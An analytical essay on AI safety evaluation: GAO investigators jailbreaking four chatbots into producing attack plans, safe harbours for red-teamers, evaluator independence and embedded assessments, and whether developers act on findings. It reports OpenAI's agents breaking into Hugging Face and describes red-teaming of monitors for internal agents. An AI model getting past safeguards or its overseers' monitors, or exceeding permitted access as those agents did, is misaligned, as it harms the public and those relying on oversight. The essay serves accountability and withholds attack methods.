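A 2026 government investigation shows how hard it can be to publish enough evidence without publishing the method. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for the US Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They asked two of the chatbots for help planning a bombing and the other two for help attacking the electrical grid.

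All four chatbots had safeguards, including refusals, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. In under 12 hours of testing, each chatbot produced information that could help an attacker, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November. GAO consulted experts, visited sites and judged the plans largely viable, although IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* notes errors such as inaccurate maps.

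FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO ran the tests without the developers' knowledge. This secrecy was reasonable, because a company that expected the investigators could have watched for them. The companies replied to the findings in letters that GAO printed in its report, dated 16 October, so they had more than a month's notice before the public heard.

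GAO withheld its prompts, its techniques for getting past the safeguards, and the name of the chatbot behind each plan. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* quotes Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology and cybersecurity audits, describing a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the research at all. He thought staying silent would be like "putting your head in the sand". GAO's choice fits the grades well, since voters and legislators can act once they know that the problem exists and how severe it is, without seeing the prompts.

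The developers needed more detail than the public did. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail it could share, so that Anthropic could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI evidently had the relevant prompts, because it replayed those behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It said three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts behind them. Nobody outside OpenAI verified this. Replaying old prompts also can't show whether an investigator who adapted to Astra's refusals would have succeeded.

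An attacker can ignore hundreds of refusals and keep the few useful answers, so three out of 325, or less than 1%, is less reassuring than it sounds. Walsh made much the same point about a company that described most of the responses as harmless answers, refusals or safer alternatives, even though the investigators had obtained what they wanted.

GAO's tests prove that someone can get past the chatbots' safeguards, but GAO accepted Anthropic's point that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the chatbots, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Even if the four tests had been identical, four successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%. The small number of trials also helps to justify leaving the chatbots' names off the individual results, since readers would have ranked the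 chatbots on one test each.

It is less clear how much the chatbots contributed. The investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate these. Anthropic objected that GAO didn't compare the results with what people could do without a chatbot. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but states that the chatbots could turn it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. It also told the companies that measuring any gain in speed was outside the investigation's scope, so the claim about speed rests on judgement, though it may well be right.

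Outsiders could check most of these claims without seeing the prompts:

| Claim | What someone needs to check it |
|---|---|
| Investigators got past the safeguards | Model versions, dates, numbers of conversations and refusals, and a trusted reviewer who has read the full transcripts |
| The plans were viable | The experts' qualifications, the standard they applied and the errors they found |
| The chatbots supplied the important parts | A breakdown of what came from the chatbots, the investigators and other sources |
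| The chatbots saved time | The hours taken by similar people using only ordinary searches |

The reviewer in the first row matters most, because without one the public has to trust either the agency or the companies it tested. CAISI or UK AISI could be the reviewer, since both already handle dangerous findings. The reviewer could publish a short statement on whether the transcripts support each claim and keep everything else confidential.

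### The safe-harbour proposal

GAO could run its tests with the authority of Congress. A graduate student who ran the same tests would probably break the companies' terms of service and could lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and 21 co-authors proposed a safe harbour, a promise that protects good-faith testers from both. They were writing about outsiders who test models after release, often uninvited.

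*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether it copied protected images. He received no warning or explanation, and soon lost hundreds of dollars in fees. Other researchers chose milder topics because they feared the consequences of studying dangerous ones. This evidence comes from informal conversations, mostly with people who did the research anyway. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out those who were scared off, so the number of unreported flaws is unknown.

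The legal half of the proposal would protect testers from lawsuits. American companies could sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, or under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. A company that adopted the safe harbour would promise not to sue, and would waive the terms of service that forbid the research. In return, testers would stay within the agreed scope, report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for the agreed period and avoid harming users. If they came across private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. A company can't promise immunity from criminal prosecution, so governments would have to deal with material that is illegal to create.

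The technical half of the proposal protects testers' accounts, since testers can lose access to the model even if nobody sues them. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or that the company could offer an open appeals process and restore accounts it suspended unfairly.

The proposal's most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of who acted in good faith. In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over this in their existing safe harbours. A company with that power could base its decision to protect a tester on how embarrassing the finding was. Knowing this, some testers would avoid the most embarrassing subjects.

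Critics may worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. Legal protection can handle this well because it depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who used a model's answer to hurt people would have no protection. Protecting accounts is harder. If a company stopped blocking anyone who claimed to be testing, a criminal could get dangerous instructions long before anyone reviewed their conduct. For the most dangerous subjects, approval in advance is therefore safer than an appeal afterwards, provided that the company can't limit approval to a few friendly universities.

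### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre made the argument to American policymakers, pointing out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had done nothing similar for AI safety research.

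Researchers' request for a copyright exemption from section 1201 failed that October, when the US Copyright Office recommended against it. The Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption wouldn't solve them. That reasoning supports the technical half of the safe-harbour proposal, since a copyright exemption can't restore a suspended account. The Office reviews exemptions every three years, so researchers can try again in the round that ends in 2027.

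Protection from prosecution is also incomplete. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). For example, it isn't clear that a tester who makes a chatbot produce racist abuse has found a security flaw.

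In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers who are sued by someone else. The protection covers tests of behaviour particular to AI systems, such as unintended outputs and ways around safeguards. A separate HackerOne safe harbour covers research on ordinary security flaws, and a company can adopt either one alone. Under HackerOne's guidelines, the company and the researcher should try to agree on whether a test was in good faith, and turn to established best practice if they can't. The company can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

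The main weakness of HackerOne's AI safe harbour is that each company has to opt in, whereas its older safe harbour for ordinary software applies by default. The launch announcement doesn't name any AI developer that has adopted the new one. A company that does adopt it keeps its existing list of systems that people may test, and can promise protection only for systems it owns or controls. A researcher who attacks an airline's chatbot may therefore have permission from the airline but not from the company that supplies the model. The commitments mostly concern legal action, so they don't replace the independent approval or appeals process that would protect researchers' accounts.

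Rules for bug bounties and disclosure programmes still differ between companies. Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its reward programme, sending reports about harmful content elsewhere. OpenAI has separate but overlapping channels for security flaws and harmful content. Anthropic lets researchers publish, but asks them to notify it first and coordinate the timing.

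Anthropic's policy also limits testers to what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. This is sensible for a stolen-password flaw, where one login is enough proof and a second only exposes more data. It fits model behaviour less well, because testers can't tell from one harmful reply whether a jailbreak works 1% or 50% of the time. Companies could solve this by letting testers repeat an attack on invented data as often as they need to measure its success rate.

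The company that commissions a test may also control what its contracted testers can publish. Independent testers have more freedom but may have nowhere to send a report. Among the 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 36% had no disclosure channel, and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents. Even among the 12 better-known systems in the *FLARE-AI* survey, only three let people report anonymously, which matters to testers who fear losing their accounts.

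The EU's code of practice goes further than most company policies. Developers who sign it agree to give suitable independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing. The evaluators must respect confidential data, avoid endangering the public and follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, about half the usual 90-day period. A developer may take longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would seriously increase the danger. Thirty business days is enough to add a filter but often not enough to retrain a model, so evaluators will sometimes have to disclose that a flaw exists while the method for exploiting it is still dangerous.

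## Can evaluators be independent of the companies they test?

Readers of an outside evaluation often can't tell how much the tested company influenced it. METR's June 2026 review of GPT-5.6 Sol is unusually open about this. In a note on independence, METR explains that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Nobody outside the two organisations can check whether OpenAI changed any of the conclusions.

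An evaluator is independent to the extent that the company's preferences don't affect what it concludes or publishes. It can be independent in some respects but not others. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the organisation accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to models and free tokens to run them.

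### How an honest evaluator can give a biased result

Financial dependence on a company biases an evaluator most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose 200 attacks on a model produce 6 clear successes and 10 replies that might count as harmful. The attack success rate is 3% if the evaluator excludes the 10 unclear replies and 8% if it includes them. Both figures are defensible, and an evaluator that hopes for another contract may choose 3% without realizing that this hope influenced its choice.

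Access to AI models can influence an evaluator much as payment can. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Without this access, an evaluator can't study the newest models, so it may have more to lose than a paid contractor with many other clients.

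A company can also get a favourable result by choosing a lenient evaluator. Suppose five competent evaluators would put the chance of a serious safeguard failure at 2%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 8%, an average of 5%. If the company knows from earlier work which evaluator is the most lenient, it can hire that one, and the public will see only the 2% estimate, even though the evaluator would have given the same estimate to any client.

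An evaluator's independence also depends on which questions it is allowed to investigate. An evaluator with permission to test only whether a model gives out dangerous instructions can't report that managers ignored their own staff's warnings. Short deadlines further limit what evaluators can test. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days, reduced the scope of its assessment, and then got only four. It noted in its disclosure that 20 business days are often necessary, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluations. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

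Evaluators and developers also know each other. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Evaluators who might later apply for a job at a company also have a reason not to antagonise its staff. But banning all such ties would exclude many qualified evaluators. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have met during their careers.

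Confidentiality contracts can force evaluators to leave out the evidence for a true conclusion. Reuters saw a contract that can stop an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the firm bases a conclusion on an alarming internal log that it can't mention, it must either soften the conclusion or let it look unsupported.

If readers know that a company can cut findings from an evaluator's report, they have less reason to believe its good results, even if the company is honest and cuts nothing. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator finds a serious problem in 80% of unsafe models and, by mistake, in 10% of acceptable ones. A reader who thought a model equally likely to be either should lower the chance that it is unsafe from 50% to 18% after seeing a report of no serious problem. But if the company removes half of all serious findings before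 publication, the same report should lower the chance only to 39%, because the evaluator may have found a problem that the company cut.

### What each level of access can establish

| What the evaluator can use | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether a user can get past the safeguards, and how often | What the model could do without them |
| Unreleased versions, versions without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning | What the model can do if safeguards fail, and whether its written reasoning shows concealment | How the company uses and supervises the model internally |
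| The model's internal activity | Possible signs of deception that its replies don't show | Whether the company acts on such signs |
| Internal systems, records and staff | Whether monitoring covers what agents really do, and whether staff follow the company's own rules | Anything the company keeps outside the agreed scope |

More access is usually better, but evaluators also need computing power and data, meaning queries to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho compared the value of the three in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They simulated auditors with small neural networks called probes, and trained each probe to do an audit with a particular combination of the three. Access ranged from the model's answers alone to its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and answer.

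One audit measured fairness as the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and found that data and computing power mattered more than access. Another audit tested whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query or substituted its answer to a different input. Access was decisive in this audit, and access to the early hidden layers helped most. The last audit used probes to detect lies in the replies of four large language models. Access to the first hidden layer was crucial, while more data and computing power helped modestly. When the probes were tested on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, more access didn't always help, but more computing power still did.

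Evaluators can use these results to bargain with companies. A company that refuses to open its model to a fairness audit could offer many more queries instead. But extra queries are a poor substitute when the auditor suspects the company of doctoring the model's answers, which is also when the company has the most reason to refuse access.

Two of the three audits used small models that only sort inputs into two classes, and other auditing methods might do better with the same resources. The experiments also tested only auditors' access to the model itself, so they don't show what an evaluator gains from reading incident reports or talking to engineers.

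### Evaluators inside the company

Nuclear power stations, banks and food factories already have on-site inspections. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* for embedding evaluators in AI developers' offices too, because some risks depend on how a company runs its systems, and an outsider with only a copy of the model can't see that.

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks red teaming some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The exercise found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, at least one of which would have been very hard to find without knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

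The second investigation took place at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, planned to spend two days there. They ended up spending six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance and that the researchers couldn't query the main model involved. The three researchers also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often unreliable.

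OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood told readers that they had also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report were influenced by a worry that developers might stop inviting evaluators in after serious incidents if the report was too damaging.

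That admission is good evidence that dependence on a company can affect even careful people it isn't paying. Their worry was reasonable, since a harsher report might have prevented a future investigation. But it also means readers can't judge how bad the incident was from the report's tone. Embedding evaluators in the company makes this problem worse, because they learn more than outsiders could but need the company's continued goodwill to do so.

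### The dispute over access and publication

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators and said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI soon endorsed their "editorial independence".

Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter on what such promises should include. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

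1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. The companies they examine don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the company's board. Redactions are limited in time and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
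4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding continues after bad news.
5. Access matches that of senior employees doing comparable work, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

More than 200 researchers eventually signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. Several signatories work for organisations that would gain access under its terms, so the companies could fairly regard it as an opening position in a negotiation. But most of its conditions would still make sense coming from someone with nothing to gain.

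Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator seems to break the first condition. It picked Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, which has a separate partnership to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also paying for the work, although it said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

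OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, they included time for a company to fix the problems found before publication. Such a delay is standard in coordinated disclosure, and it is reasonable if it is short and fixed.

OpenAI then fired three safety employees. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact, claimed OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni said he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The third employee, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed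 an executive's email. She said she still had access from recruiting work. She warned colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

OpenAI disputes this. It said all three had mishandled sensitive information, and it didn't connect the dismissals with METR. AFP's *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* quotes a memo in which a research executive told staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. There isn't enough public evidence to tell who is right. But employees who saw METR's contact lose his job may be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, whatever the real reason was.

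In October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position in some of its talks. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether a report had major redactions.

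On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and much deeper access.

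OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators a month later: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The published terms differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs |
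| Main restriction | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

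All three evaluators can tell the public if redactions cause a problem. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce's restriction on internal models leaves a serious gap, because an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found that a similar model was dangerous, the public wouldn't learn that from the report.

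Critics focused on Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would deter employees with something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

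In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but noted that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He cited a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down.

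By the end of November, Anthropic had given one evaluator most of what Amodei promised. OpenAI had accepted outside reports that it couldn't veto, but hadn't provided the access Altman promised. Transluce's pilot was due to start in early December, and OpenAI and METR still had to agree on the scope of a second assessment. Both companies were still choosing their own evaluators, on terms that varied by agreement.

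### What the companies stand to lose

Evaluators who work inside several companies will learn secrets that each company wants to keep from the others. METR worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI within six months. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture for this reason, though it says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. It also keeps METR's embedded team separate, so that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team sees.

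Trade secrets can include information that evaluators need to judge safety. Some ways of building a model make its reasoning harder to monitor, and the three dismissed OpenAI employees urged the company not to give up the ability to monitor it. An evaluator who can't see the architecture may be unable to tell whether a monitor will keep working.

Security risks justify controlling how evaluators work more than they justify keeping them out. A stolen login could give an attacker access to a model without safeguards, but Charnock and colleagues point out that having evaluators use company computers in a company office can be safer than letting them connect over the internet. The case for withholding customers' data is simpler, because the customers haven't agreed to let an evaluator read it. Even the Forum's letter makes an exception for this data.

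Inexperienced evaluators can also make mistakes, and even METR got its first estimate of GPT-5.4's abilities wrong. A company could lose customers over a false alarm before anyone retracts it. This risk justifies letting the company check a draft for errors and publish a reply, but not requiring newcomers to get the company's approval, as Anthropic does, because the company could then block a correct finding as easily as a mistaken one. An experienced evaluator could review a newcomer's draft instead.

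A company that volunteers for scrutiny also takes legal risks that its rivals avoid. After a data breach at Capital One, for example, an American court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its own security consultant. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could have the right to withdraw before publication. Companies would then agree to evaluations more readily, but the evaluations would be much less useful, since companies would tend to withdraw when the results were bad. If the risk of volunteering keeps companies away, it would be fairer to require the same assessment of all of them.

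### Ways to reduce the dependence

Pooled funding would break the link between an evaluator's findings and its next payment. Each developer could pay a fee based on its revenue into a common fund, which would pay evaluators regardless of what they concluded. Someone other than the developers would have to run the fund, because otherwise the developers could jointly cut off an unwelcome evaluator. Pooling wouldn't have helped METR and Redwood at OpenAI, though, because they feared losing access rather than funding.

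Assigning evaluators to companies would address the companies' power to choose them. In the example of the five evaluators, random assignment would produce an average estimate of 5%, instead of the 2% that the company could get by choosing. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison isn't perfect. One important difference is that regulators send the bank examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR. A public body could assign the evaluator and let the company object to individuals on security grounds. A legal requirement to hire an auditor doesn't by itself remove the company's choice. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance, but lets them choose the auditor.

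A cooling-off period can protect a developer's secrets by barring evaluators from joining a rival, or protect evaluators' judgement by barring them from joining the company they are examining. The public has more reason to care about the second purpose. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have examined. AI evaluation is a field of a few dozen organisations, so a long ban might drive good people out of it. A one-year ban for those who lead an assessment seems a sensible place to start.

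Companies should be allowed to redact only for reasons on a short list, and each redaction should expire, since a valuable secret about an unreleased model may become common knowledge within months. Evaluators also need the right to announce that a redaction affected their conclusions. Suppose that in the earlier example the company still removes half the serious findings, but the evaluator always says so. If a report has no serious finding and no such notice, the chance that the model is unsafe again falls to 18%. If it carries the notice, the chance rises to 89%, as much as if the finding itself had been published, so the company can protect its secret without making the model look safer.

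AEF-1 applies the same idea to the whole evaluation. Evaluators who adopt it, including SecureBio, METR and Transluce, answer a list of questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. It can't compel a company to offer better terms, but it lets readers see bad ones. SecureBio, for example, disclosed that it had four days with Astra.

Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a more ambitious system of audits in January 2026. It has four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from audits of limited length to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would stop a company from using the same word for a week of testing a chatbot and a year of auditing inside its offices. But the levels only measure how thorough an audit is, so even the highest would need separate rules about who picks and pays the auditor.

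Even with these measures, an embedded evaluator has less freedom than an outsider with an ordinary account. A university team or journalist can test the public product without an invitation and publish without the company's permission, but can't see how the company supervises its agents. The two kinds of evaluator can check each other's findings. If outsiders keep finding faults in a product that an embedded evaluator has praised, the public has a reason to ask what the evaluator wasn't allowed to see or say.

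## Who makes sure that findings are acted on?

Even when an evaluator has deep access, full editorial freedom and a correct finding, the developer can still release the model unchanged. In 2024, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that describing red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without making them safer. They examined six exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat, Gopher and the models at DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers.

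A review of six red-teaming exercises found that people used the term "red teaming" for very different work, from crowdworkers coaxing a chatbot into insults to programs that altered a prompt until the model failed. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its cost. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Some of the proposed remedies were only ideas, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had dealt with the risks.

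Whether findings are acted on depends partly on who does the testing. An internal team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release, while an external team may recommend it but can't enforce it. Feffer and colleagues also found that most of the weaknesses academics reported to companies persisted. In one exception, researchers told OpenAI they had found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data. OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed only after the researchers published their findings 90 days later. It also changed its terms of use to forbid such attacks, which might deter other researchers but is unlikely to deter criminals.

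Six cases are a small sample, and Feffer and colleagues found them by searching news stories and public reports. A company that quietly drops a model after a bad test seldom publishes a report about it. Red teaming can also be useful without blocking a release. OpenAI, for example, restricted Voice Engine after small-scale tests instead of abandoning it. Feffer and colleagues say that in every case red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But the tests came with no rule about what had to happen next, and showing how much that matters requires counting what happened after each test.

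### The fate of 179 serious findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, attempts that count. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The team picked out 211 that were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might count as a hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the team's criteria for significant risk.

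The team found no specific and proportionate response on the public record for 154 of the 179 (86%). A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding. The team could document some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action.

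Companies may have ignored fewer dangers than the 86% figure suggests. A company may repair a flaw quietly to avoid alerting attackers. It may have already found the flaw itself and see no reason to credit anyone else. It may also replace the model before repairing it. Deciding whether a response is proportionate takes judgment, so another team might get a somewhat different figure. A count of published findings can also miss those that evaluators report only to the developer, and the two may cooperate more closely in those cases.

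The figure does limit how optimistic an outsider can be. Only 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%, had a qualifying response. If companies acted on a share *a* of the findings and publicly credited the evaluator in a share *c* of those cases, then

*a* × *c* = 0.14

If companies acted on half of the findings, they gave credit in only 28% of those cases, and if they acted on all of them, in only 14%. That is possible, but a hospital choosing between two models can't tell a company that repairs nearly everything and hardly ever mentions it from one that repairs very little.

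The 14% figure could also overstate the companies' response, because a new filter counts as a specific measure even if it doesn't work. Either way, the study doesn't support Majumdar and Chavan's assumption that developers fix every reported weakness before the next round of testing.

### What a developer needs in order to act

Feffer and colleagues end with questions for anyone planning a red-teaming exercise, including who will make the fixes and how anyone will know whether they worked. The failures of the past two years suggest that a serious finding needs a named owner, a deadline, a release decision that it can change, a verified fix and a public record.

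**Each finding needs a named owner** who can spend money and delay a launch, not a tester who can only file a report. When OpenAI's agents caused an outage before the Hugging Face break-in, the security staff and the leaders handling it each had part of the finding, and nobody was responsible for all of it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have become more complete but sometimes still don't make clear who has the authority to decide.

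A deadline for fixing a flaw needs a consequence. In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI acted after the researchers published, although it had known about the flaw for 90 days. Inside a company, if the owner hasn't fixed a flaw in a payment tool by the agreed date, for example, the tool could switch off until someone senior signs a reason for keeping it on.

Findings need to be able to change the release decision. OpenAI seems not to have decided beforehand how to respond if testers had concerns about the sycophantic GPT-4o, and it gave more weight to favourable figures than to their doubts. The Future of Life Institute wants companies to replace vague thresholds with numerical ones, which help only if the tests are long enough to check them. It also wants Anthropic to restore the commitment to pause development that it recently weakened.

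Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to act on findings. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independence and supplement the company's expertise "in appropriate contexts". An assessor in that role advises the company but can't stop a launch.

The UK AI Security Institute couldn't verify OpenAI's final repairs to GPT-5.5's safeguards. After a developer repairs a safeguard, someone else should repeat the original attack and its variations, because a repair that only the developer has tested deserves about as much confidence as the original safeguard.

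**A public record** should state what the evaluator found, what the developer did about it and who checked the result, leaving out any method that would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Readers could then compare an evaluator's recommendations with the company's replies and judge whether the promised action is enough. Detailed reports take more work to prepare, and they need careful editing because they are more likely to expose a weakness.

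A developer can be fairly good at each of the five steps and still fail to get most findings through all of them. If each step happens for 80% of findings, independently of the others, only about 33% of findings complete all five. For 80% to do so, each step would have to happen about 96% of the time. Spending more on testing won't help a company much if its findings stall at later steps.

### Air crashes, drugs and nuclear plants

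Other industries had to solve this problem after people died. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies. Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal arrangements for response, repair, verification and follow-up.

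The US National Transportation Safety Board is one of the most influential bodies in aviation, although it has no power to give orders. It investigates crashes and recommends changes, much like METR or the UK institute does for AI models. But when it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must by law answer in writing within 90 days and give its reasons if it refuses. The board then publishes its opinion of the answer, sometimes under the label "Open—Unacceptable Response". AI developers usually don't have to explain to anyone why they ignored an evaluator.

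The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue binding orders called airworthiness directives. Each one specifies an unsafe condition, the work needed to correct it and the time allowed, and airlines may not fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. An order can still fail to correct the fault. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to revise the flight manual. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft, and the FAA let it return only after Boeing had changed the flight-control software and pilots had received new training. The manual revision was specific, prompt and public, but it left the software unchanged, which a simple count of responses would not have shown. The FAA had also delegated much of the aircraft's original certification to Boeing's own employees,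 so giving a regulator legal powers doesn't guarantee an independent review.

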